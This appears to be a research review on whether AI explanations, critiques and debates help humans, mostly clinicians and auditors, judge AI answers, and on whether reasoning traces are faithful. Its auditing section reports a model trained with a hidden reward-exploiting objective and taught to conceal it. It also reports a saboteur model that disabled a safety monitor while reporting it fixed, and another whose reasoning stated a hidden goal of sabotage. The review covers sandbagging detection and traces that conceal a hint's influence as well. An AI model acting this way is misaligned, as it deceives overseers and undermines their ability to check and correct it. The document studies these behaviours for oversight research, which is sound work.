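Most of the people in these experiments were students or online workers with no special training in the task. Experts might gain more from an AI's reasoning, because they can check steps that a beginner has to take on trust. If the AI reports fluid at the base of the left lung, a radiologist can check that part of the X-ray. But experts might gain less, because they can read the X-ray themselves and compare their conclusion with the AI's answer. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, the few people who already knew the answer did best without any explanation.

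Each argument could be right for some problems. Seeing an AI's reasoning should help experts most when they can check the steps but wouldn't have found the answer alone, as when a Go professional follows the sequence of moves predicted by a superhuman program. It should help least when the case is routine, or when the steps are as hard to judge as the answer.

Much of the best evidence comes from medicine, and it is mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, covers 13 studies of whether explanations change how well clinicians perform with an AI. Performance improved in five, didn't change in six and got worse in two. This count gives small studies as much weight as large ones and combines very different kinds of explanation.

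### Explanations drawn on the image

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations keep clinicians from being misled by a biased model. Their 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read short cases about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Each then saw three cases with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half also saw an explanation, which was an image showing which parts of the patient's X-ray had influenced the model.

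| Accuracy of clinicians | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

With the biased model, people who saw explanations did 2.3 percentage points better, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). At the top of that range, the explanations would have undone more than half of the 11.3-point drop the model caused, but not all of it.

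This is discouraging because the explanations contained the clue that clinicians needed. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the biased models using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Perhaps this didn't help because a highlight shows only which part of the image the model used. A clinician who sees a bright patch over a rib can't tell whether the model used the bone or the lung behind it.

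Specialists gained little from highlights either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, another 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced it. The second rise wasn't significant.

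Better drawings might help more. In a 2022 American experiment, 220 doctors judged eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was wrong about two of them. Some doctors saw a box around the abnormal area, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. Three radiologists had prepared both kinds of explanation. When the advice was right, doctors who saw boxes were correct 92.8% of the time, and those who saw typical X-rays were correct 85.3% of the time. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance. Every doctor saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than none.

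The advice mattered far more than how the AI explained it. On one normal X-ray, 92% of doctors were right when the AI correctly called it normal, but only 30% were right when it suggested pneumonia. Doctors also agreed with the AI faster when they saw boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. This looks more like a greater willingness to accept advice than better checking.

### Explanations in words

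A written explanation can name a finding for the doctor to look for. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested such explanations with 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays: 20 with only the AI's suggestion, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The AI was right 70% of the time. The written explanations were post-hoc and about a sentence long, in the style of the radiology reports the model had learned from.

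Overall accuracy was about the same in all four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw only the written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than people who saw only the heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than people who saw both.

Kayser and colleagues conclude that written explanations lead to "severe overreliance", but this seems too strong. People agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they had a written explanation, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. The two comparisons above are also with other explanations. Compared with no explanation, the clear increase in overreliance came when the AI's diagnosis was wrong but its text was fairly accurate, where people were 10.1 points more likely to agree.

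That exception is a problem for the idea that experts are safe because they can check the steps. A cloudy patch on an X-ray can come from pneumonia, fluid or bleeding. If the AI describes the patch correctly but names the wrong cause, a doctor who checks the description will find it accurate. The mistake is in inferring the cause from the patch, which takes more skill to judge.

Participants liked the written explanations best. They thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although all four versions were equally accurate.

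### Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial closest to this question. In it, 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. They typed in their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. One group worked without AI. Each of the others saw one of three things from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that ended in a diagnosis.

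The table leaves out the group that worked without AI. The published percentages are split by whether GPT-4's explanation was correct, so the figures for diagnoses followed are either calculated from those percentages or given as ranges.

| | Diagnosis only | Five diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy (first choice) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working without AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
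| Right diagnoses followed | 89% | 75–88% | 92% |
| Wrong diagnoses followed | 28% | 63–80% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). But they followed about 30% of the wrong diagnoses, compared with 28% for those who saw only the diagnosis. Their d' was about 1.9 with the reasoning and 1.8 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Spitzer and colleagues say that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors, which may be true compared with the list of five but not compared with the diagnosis alone.

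The 7.2 points seem to come entirely from cases that GPT-4 got right. It diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it didn't. The extra case accounts for roughly four of the points, and the other three come from radiologists following its correct diagnoses slightly more often.

The researchers tried to adjust for this problem. In a statistical model that accounted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the reasoning group still did better (p = 0.016). The researchers also ran a test limited to cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists scored 94% with reasoning and 90% with the diagnosis alone, but the difference wasn't significant. They point out that this test leaves out some of the cases in which reasoning could have mattered most.

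Another result suggests that the radiologists didn't check the reasoning closely. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they followed it 91% of the time if the reasoning was also correct, and 94% of the time if the reasoning contained errors. If they had checked each step, the errors should have led some of them to reject the diagnosis. They may have read the scan themselves and compared their diagnosis with GPT-4's, which would fit the argument that experts don't need the reasoning.

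The list of five did surprisingly badly, even though it offered alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. But GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases in this format, compared with four or five in the others. The extra wrong diagnoses may also have been unusually convincing.

### Sources that a doctor can read

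*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied doctors using an AI system that searched guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answered dermatology questions with links to its sources. The 46 participants, all but three of whom had finished specialist training, each answered 16 questions. For each question, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the AI's answer, and then gave a final answer.

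Doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 of their own mistakes and dropped 23 right answers. They adopted the AI's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and gave up their own answer 35% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. These rates correspond to a d' of about 0.7, somewhat better than the 0.4 from the datasets of Berger and colleagues, who also counted only disagreements with the AI.

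What the doctors did depended heavily on whether they thought a source backed the AI.

| | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the AI's right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Gave up their own right answer when the AI was wrong | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Sources were a useful but not very reliable sign that the AI was right. In these disagreements, doctors thought a source supported 71% of the AI's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones.

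In Chanda and colleagues' study, the doctors judged the support themselves, so it wasn't assigned at random. The researchers told them to rate each source regardless of whether they believed the answer, but doctors the AI had already convinced may still have judged its sources more generously. Every doctor also saw the sources, so it's unclear how much of the rise in accuracy came from the sources and how much from the AI's answer alone.

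### Experience and wrong advice

Other recent trials show how well doctors cope with an AI's errors. They varied only the AI's advice, so they don't show whether seeing its reasoning helps. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

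Doctors offered error-free recommendations gave the right main diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors offered recommendations with planted errors. If the errors lowered accuracy only in the three cases that contained them, accuracy in those cases fell by about 29 percentage points. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted it, so the effect on doctors who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger.

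Agreeing with a wrong answer isn't always overreliance, though, because doctors can make the same mistake without help. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), doctors' diagnoses matched the AI's wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations with the AI and 19 of 47 without it. The difference could be due to chance.

More experience does seem to help people resist wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

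| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, experience made almost no difference. When they were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, though they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The groups were small, but the result directly supports the idea that skill at a task helps people judge an AI's output. The study didn't vary explanations, so it doesn't show whether seeing the AI's reasoning would have helped the experienced radiologists more than the others.

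Few studies test both experts and novices. The experiment with boxes and typical X-rays varied the explanation and included two levels of expertise, with 132 radiologists, mostly trainees, and 88 doctors who worked in internal or emergency medicine. When the advice was right, boxes helped the radiologists only if the AI reported low confidence, and helped the other doctors only if it reported high confidence. Perhaps low confidence prompted the radiologists to look at the evidence, while the other doctors trusted the box only when confidence was high. The pattern was barely significant (p = 0.04), so it may not replicate.

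The gap in usefulness ratings between right and wrong advice was also larger for radiologists than for the other doctors. This suggests that radiologists were better at telling the two apart, though their ratings may not reflect the decisions they made.

Spitzer and colleagues compared two kinds of expert, general radiologists and specialists. On cases in their own specialty, specialists gained 13.0 points over working without AI when they saw reasoning and 7.9 when they saw only the diagnosis. Seeing the reasoning therefore added about five points for specialists, compared with 7.2 for all radiologists, so greater expertise didn't obviously make the reasoning more useful. A proper test would give both experts and novices the same answers with and without reasoning, and none of these trials did that.

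### Auditors who look inside the model

Doctors can rarely check an argument line by line, because so many steps depend on how they read an image. People who audit AI systems can come closer, since they work with computer code, training documents and records of what a model did. (Experts can also check the code that AI-written critiques discuss, but the critiques give them objections to the code, not the reasoning behind it.) An auditor's job is also broader than making one diagnosis, because she has to judge whether a model that gives good answers has an aim its developers didn't intend.

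Marks, Treutlein and colleagues turned this into a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to do whatever reward models supposedly rate highly, even when users wouldn't want it. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed quirks of reward models, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate, and then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. The model also began exploiting the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim rather than 47 separate habits. They also trained it not to reveal this aim when questioned.

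Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. Three had access to its internals and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and didn't find it.

All three succeeded by finding the small set of training documents that described the quirks. One way to find them was to use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many features, some of which respond to a recognisable topic. An auditor can then search for the documents that activate a suspicious feature. Another way was to question the model so aggressively that its answers revealed secret information.

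The fastest team used sparse autoencoders, but Marks and colleagues later found that a simpler search for documents with a similar meaning could have led to the same solution. They also found other uses of sparse autoencoders that beat this search. The training data seems to have helped more than the model's internals, because every successful team needed the documents and there was more than one way to find them.

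Four teams are too few to settle how much access matters. If access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. The three successful teams had both internals and data, so their success can't show what either kind of access would have achieved alone. The teams also differed in size and background. The training documents stated the quirks outright, which made the game easier than a real case in which bad behavior develops from many small influences.

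Later exercises with human auditors have also been small. The UK's AI Security Institute tested ten methods for detecting models that underperform on purpose, but only two teams took part, one of which built the models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) had one human auditor, Sam Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits. He had two hours to sort five models, three of which other researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. An AI agent had already tested the models and produced about 2,100 records of their behaviour, with scores and summaries.

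Bowman classified all five correctly, which someone guessing at random would do one time in 32. The AI agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage in individual records, but lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them. Bowman found the evidence by reading the records with the most worrying scores.

Two of those records show what an expert can gain from reading the full text. In one, a model had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model changed the code so that the monitor searched for nothing, then reported that the service was fixed. A programmer can see the sabotage by reading the edit, but not from the report alone. In the other, a model rightly refused an unauthorised request to release another AI system. An overseer who saw only the refusal would have approved, but the model's reasoning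 mentioned a "hidden goal" of sabotaging Anthropic and the possibility that refusing would earn it more freedom to do so later.

The test was easy in one respect, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Treutlein and colleagues didn't have a second auditor work without seeing the models' reasoning, so it's unclear how many saboteurs Bowman would have caught from the models' actions alone.

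Researchers can get larger samples by using AI agents as the auditors, though the results may not apply to people. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation, and had an agent investigate them with different tools. The agent did worse with tools that read or changed a model's internal activity than with the best tools that used only prompts and replies.

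*How to train your model organism* (2026) also used an AI agent as the auditor, this time on 163 models with planted biases. All three tools for examining the models' internals helped the agent identify a racial bias, but one of them lowered its score for identifying an age bias by 0.21. Even without these tools, the agent was much more successful with models that more often put their bias into words (a correlation of 0.79).

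## Does it help to show the case against the answer?

Most of the explanations in these experiments gave only reasons for the AI's answer. They are weak evidence that the answer is right, because a capable model can also write a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. Suppose a model can write convincing explanations for 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If half of its answers are right, a convincing explanation raises the chance that an answer is right from 50% to 70%. If the model can instead write convincing explanations for 90% of wrong answers, a convincing explanation raises the chance only to 51%.

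An overseer might learn more by also seeing the best case against the answer, which should look weaker if the answer is right. Researchers have tried three ways to provide it:

1. In a two-sided explanation, one model writes both cases and the overseer weighs them. Palod and colleagues got both cases from a single prompt.
2. In a critique, a second model gets the question and the first model's answer, and lists the errors it finds. The overseer then checks each one.
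3. In a debate, two models, usually copies of the same one, defend rival answers. They make opening statements and reply to each other for a few rounds, and then a judge picks an answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to train AI. If lies are harder to defend than to refute, models that get rewarded for winning debates should learn to tell the truth.

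### Fact-checking with both sides

In the exam experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers with the two-sided explanation than with the trace, but also fewer right ones. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had found a similar trade-off. They asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to be as misleading as possible.

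Five groups of 16 people took part. One saw only the claim. Each of the other four also saw either ten passages from Wikipedia, ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, ChatGPT's arguments for both verdicts, or both the passages and the explanation of ChatGPT's verdict. ChatGPT wrote its explanations and arguments from the same ten passages, and its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

| | Claim only | Passages | One-sided explanation | Two-sided explanation | Passages and one-sided explanation |
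|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was right | 61% | 79% | 87% | 73% | 87% |
| Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% | 56% | 43% |
| d' (calculated) | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

The d' values treat agreeing with ChatGPT's verdict as accepting it, even in the groups that never saw the verdict.

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its one-sided explanation did worse than people who had no help at all. The two-sided explanation removed this problem, but people scored 14 points lower on the claims that ChatGPT had got right. The d' was almost the same for both explanations, so seeing both sides made people less inclined to agree with ChatGPT but no better at telling when it was right. On these figures, the two-sided explanation improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time.

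The passages did at least as well as the two-sided explanation, though the groups were too small to detect a modest difference. People spent 2.5 minutes on each claim with the passages, compared with 1.0 minute with the one-sided explanation.

One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third for career wins. ChatGPT argued both for and against the claim, citing Wikipedia each time, and the argument against it gave his correct rank, fifth. Seeing both arguments helps, because the reader knows exactly which fact to look up. But she still has to look it up, and some people chose the wrong side.

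People also got help from ChatGPT's failures. In 27% of the comments the researchers analysed, both arguments supported the same verdict, and people went with it. Sometimes ChatGPT was told to explain why a claim was false and said it was true instead. A model that follows instructions better would give people fewer of these clues, so two-sided explanations could become less useful as models improve.

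### Critiques of computer code

A critique can be quicker to check than a whole argument, because it points to a particular place in the answer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4, to find bugs in ChatGPT's code. Paid reviewers hid subtle bugs in the code, described each one, and ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained CriticGPT on these rankings using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

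In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens only files in a folder called /safedir. Its code checked whether the file's location started with the folder's name. CriticGPT objected that someone could get around this by giving another folder a similar name. A programmer can confirm the objection in seconds, since "/safedir2" also starts with "/safedir".

CriticGPT caught more of the hidden bugs than human reviewers working on their own. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each task. On code with bugs that ChatGPT had made, people preferred AI critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

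CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and longer critiques contained more of them. When reviewers edited its critiques, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. They often deleted its comments but seldom added their own.

All the code in these tests had a known bug, and the researchers rated the critiques, not people's decisions about the code. So the tests don't show how often an invented bug would lead someone to reject good code. That could happen often. If 95 out of 100 programs are correct and a critic invents a serious bug in a fifth of the correct ones, the reviewer gets 19 false alarms and at most five real ones.

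Some newer work on critics replaces the human judge with a weaker AI model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared three kinds of training, in which the judge saw an answer alone, an answer with a critique, or an answer with a critique and a reply to it. When the researchers weakened the judge so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself, adding the critique helped it stay accurate as training went on, and adding the reply helped further. With a normal judge, adding the reply made no difference. People who can't solve a problem themselves may also benefit from seeing the reply, but this experiment didn't test human judges.

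### Debates about a hidden story

The first debate experiments with people, two studies from 2022, found that short debates didn't help participants answer hard reading questions, according to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports a better result with longer debates. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge couldn't see. The judge saw the question, two possible answers, the arguments, and short quotations that software had confirmed were in the story. Most debaters were human, many of them from New York University's debate team.

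For comparison, other judges questioned a single advocate, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after questioning a single advocate (p = 0.04). Single advocates for the wrong answer convinced the judge 40% of the time.

Debaters showed the judge less of the story than single advocates did, an average of 3.5% compared with 5.8%, so the benefit of debate probably came from having an opponent rather than from seeing more of the story. In about half of the mistakes with a single advocate, the judge had failed to get a key piece of evidence out of someone arguing for the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote that evidence.

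When GPT-4 replaced the debaters, debate no longer helped. Judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after hearing a single advocate. GPT-4 rarely quoted useful evidence and was bad at defending wrong answers. When it argued alone, judges were right more often if it defended the wrong answer (87%) than if it defended the right one (74%).

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar questions and a later model, GPT-4-Turbo. For each argument, they generated 16 versions and kept the most persuasive. People were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78% with a single AI advocate, and 88% with a debate. The single-advocate and debate formats had the same 900-word limit. Roughly speaking, information about the story added 18 percentage points, even though it came from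 an advocate who was wrong half the time, and an opponent added another ten.

Judges who could ask the debaters questions did no better than judges who only read the transcript. Judges made mistakes after a debate most often because the debater with the right answer had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

### More recent debates

These experiments are old, and they made the AI the expert artificially, by hiding a story from the judge. An overseer may also start with a strong opinion. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the single advocate, and cited sources in both roles.

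Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with a debate, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single advocate. The advantage of debate was clear for people with mainstream views but not for sceptics, who improved with either format.

The published figures imply that people ended up agreeing with the single advocate 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. That gives a d' of about 0.67 and a strong tendency to accept. Someone with the same d' and no such tendency would have been right about 63% of the time, still below the 70% for debate. So debate seems to have made people better at telling true claims from false ones, as well as less ready to agree.

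Carro and colleagues tested debates by Claude Opus 4.5 on ten scientific and technological topics. The judges weren't experts, but nothing was hidden from them. One debate was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only gave up on research into them. The debater with the right answer cited Concorde, the supersonic airliner. The other debater wrote, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist," in the same round, before seeing the argument about Concorde.

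In the main comparison, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among 92 people who saw a debate. It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among 80 people who saw a single advocate, while their confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. But the debate group started well below 50%, so it had more room to improve, and 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing for a group of that size.

In two of the paper's other experiments, people also read a debate before discussing it with others. Across all three experiments, the 324 people who read a debate went from 48% correct to 59%, an improvement that is very unlikely to be chance. It's less certain that debate beat the single advocate, because few people saw the advocate. A ten-point gap in final accuracy would occur by chance about one time in nine.

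| | What the judge lacked | Single advocate | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | The story | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | The story | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | The AI's reference sources | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Expert knowledge | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

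Debate did better in four of the five comparisons. Final accuracy was much higher when debaters could quote a text that settled the question, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the quotations alone.

The comparison also favors debate, because the single advocate was wrong half the time and most AI systems that people use are wrong less often. If people behaved as they did in the COVID-19 experiment, a single advocate that was right more than about 70% of the time would lead to more correct decisions than a debate. People would still accept 63% of its wrong answers, so debate could be the better choice where missing an error would do serious harm.

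### Is the truth easier to defend?

The argument for debate is that a false answer must conflict with some fact, and the opponent only needs to expose one conflict. This works only if the opponent knows the fact and can prove it, and the judge sees why it matters.

In a tournament between 20 AI debaters with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Khan and colleagues found some evidence that showing the case against an answer helps. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more skilled ones. But when AIs argued without an opponent, they misled the judge more often as they became more persuasive.

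But the debaters could prove what they said by quoting the story. The researchers warn that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to tell. They also point out that developers had trained these models to be honest, so some of the advantage of arguing for the truth may have come from the models being bad at lying.

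A false case can be about as easy to argue as a true one when the facts allow more than one interpretation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about four detective stories they hadn't read. One debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious. Both could use any fact in the story but couldn't invent any.

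In most of the debates, the researchers had one side use a rhetorical trick, such as technical jargon, a logical fallacy or extra length. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was accusing the culprit. Such tricks may have a smaller effect in general, because the researchers kept only those that had swayed at least one of six AI judges.

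People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If the two groups were about the same size, the average is 52%, hardly better than guessing. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order. However, the truthful side always spoke first in the same two mysteries and second in the other two, so the gap could also be due to the latter two being harder.

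People whose written reasons focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. People chose for themselves what to focus on, so this doesn't prove that pointing them to the evidence would help. But it fits the results with hidden stories, where an opponent helped partly because they could quote text that the other side had left out.

The opponent also has to know more than the judge, or it mostly gives the judge more text to read. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) proposes that debate helps when the opponent is better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its experiments with AI judges are consistent with this.

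A debate may not expose a mistake that both sides make. Two copies of a model learned from the same data, so if one has a wrong figure, the other probably has it too and won't challenge it. The judge may then take the figure as agreed. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports that models persuade better when they defend a position they already hold, so if both copies hold the same false belief, the one defending the wrong answer has the advantage.

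In the experiments, the researchers tried to make sure that one of the two answers was right. In real use, both could be wrong, and a judge who has to pick a winner would then pick a wrong answer. Even though the questions had been checked, Michael and colleagues traced 13% of the wrong verdicts after debates to bad questions, including some where the supposedly right answer was plainly wrong.

The cases for and against an answer can also rely on the same incomplete source. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, the ten passages contained all the necessary evidence for about 80% of the claims. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 80% of the time on those claims, but only 68% of the time when some of the evidence was missing. People in every group that had help also made more mistakes when evidence was missing, including those who had read both cases.

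## Is the reasoning on display the reasoning that produced the answer?

In the experiments so far, people used an AI's reasoning to judge its answer, and their scores didn't depend on whether the model had really reached the answer that way. This does matter to an overseer who wants to know why the model gave its answer, for example because she suspects that something improper influenced it.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing traces for both validity and faithfulness. An overseer also needs to be able to read the trace. A trace can have any one of these properties without the others.

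A valid trace has correct steps that lead to the answer. "A foot has 12 inches, so a 120-inch wall is 10 feet long" is valid no matter who wrote it or why.

A faithful trace reflects what caused the answer. Suppose a user says she thinks the answer is B, and the model picks B because she said so. A trace that instead shows a correct calculation of B is valid but unfaithful. A faithful trace would read "the user thinks it's B, so B", even though that is a bad argument.

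A trace is readable if a person can follow it. A trace written in a private shorthand could be valid and faithful but still useless to an overseer. The readability ratings described earlier measure only whether a person can follow the trace.

### Search displays and written reasoning

A Go program's search display is faithful in a limited way, since it comes from the search that chose the move. But it doesn't show which features of the positions led the program's network to rate one at 60% and another at 45%.

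A language model writes its reasoning trace one token at a time and has no separate record of a search to display. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so the trace can influence the answer. But that text also includes the original question, so something in the question can influence the answer without passing through the trace.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this with a diagram. If the trace is faithful, the prompt P affects the answer A only through the chain of thought C:

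P → C → A.

One way to test whether the displayed reasoning produced the answer is to measure how much the prompt (P) still helps you predict the answer (A) once you have the reasoning trace (C). This quantity is the conditional mutual information, I(P; A | C), and the test is whether it is close to zero. If a hint in the prompt changes the answer but barely changes the trace, you still need the prompt to predict the answer, so the quantity is above zero.

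A value near zero doesn't guarantee that the trace mentions everything that mattered, though. A hint could lead the model to make an early mistake that favors the hinted answer, and the remaining steps could follow from that mistake. A reader could then predict the answer from the trace even though it never mentions the hint.

Traces may matter more on hard problems. Nwadike and colleagues point out that a single pass through a network of this kind can do only a limited number of steps in sequence. If a problem needs more, the model has to write down partial results and use them later.

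### The hint test

Researchers can't look up the true cause of an answer, so they often plant one:

1. They ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
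4. They check how many of those traces acknowledge the hint's influence.

*Thought Branches* (2025) credits this approach to earlier work, including *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Yanda Chen and others, 2025). According to *Thought Branches*, that work showed that a hint can change a model's answers even when the trace never mentions the hint.

The score depends on several choices. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 100 questions and acknowledges the hint in 40 of those traces, for a score of 40%. Models sometimes change their answers when asked the same question again, even without a hint. If 20 of the 100 answers would have switched anyway, the hint caused only 80 switches, and the score should be 50%. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance. It also uses only wrong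 hints, on questions that the model had answered correctly without them.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as an acknowledgement. A trace might reach an answer without using the hint and then note that the professor agrees. *Lie to Me* (2026) therefore has other AI models judge whether each trace depends on the hint or merely mentions it. But it cuts each trace to 4,000 characters first, so the judges would miss any acknowledgement in the part that was cut.

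*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Thought Branches* describes one way this might happen, in which the hint adds a slight bias that builds up over many steps. In that case, the steps in the trace did produce the answer, but the trace is incomplete because it doesn't show the hint's influence on them.

An incomplete trace is almost as bad as a false one for an overseer looking for hidden influences. The researchers also know what to look for because they planted the hint, but she doesn't.

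### Altering the trace

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, changed the trace instead of the question. They asked three openly available models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein was on more than 99% of the lists. They then began the model's trace with a reason to leave him out and let the model continue.

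Some of the reasons were plausible, for example that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. Others were extreme, such as "I HATE HUMAN." The researchers then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein. They did this with 50 kinds of list, 100 times for each model and type of reason.

| Model and inserted reason | Lists that still had the expected item | Explanations that gave the inserted reason | The same, for lists without the item (calculated maximum) |
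|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, extreme | 26.4% | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, plausible | 43.6% | 35.3% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, extreme | 8.1% | 17.9% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, plausible | 7.1% | 70.9% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, extreme | 7.8% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, plausible | 13.9% | 14.2% | 16.5% |

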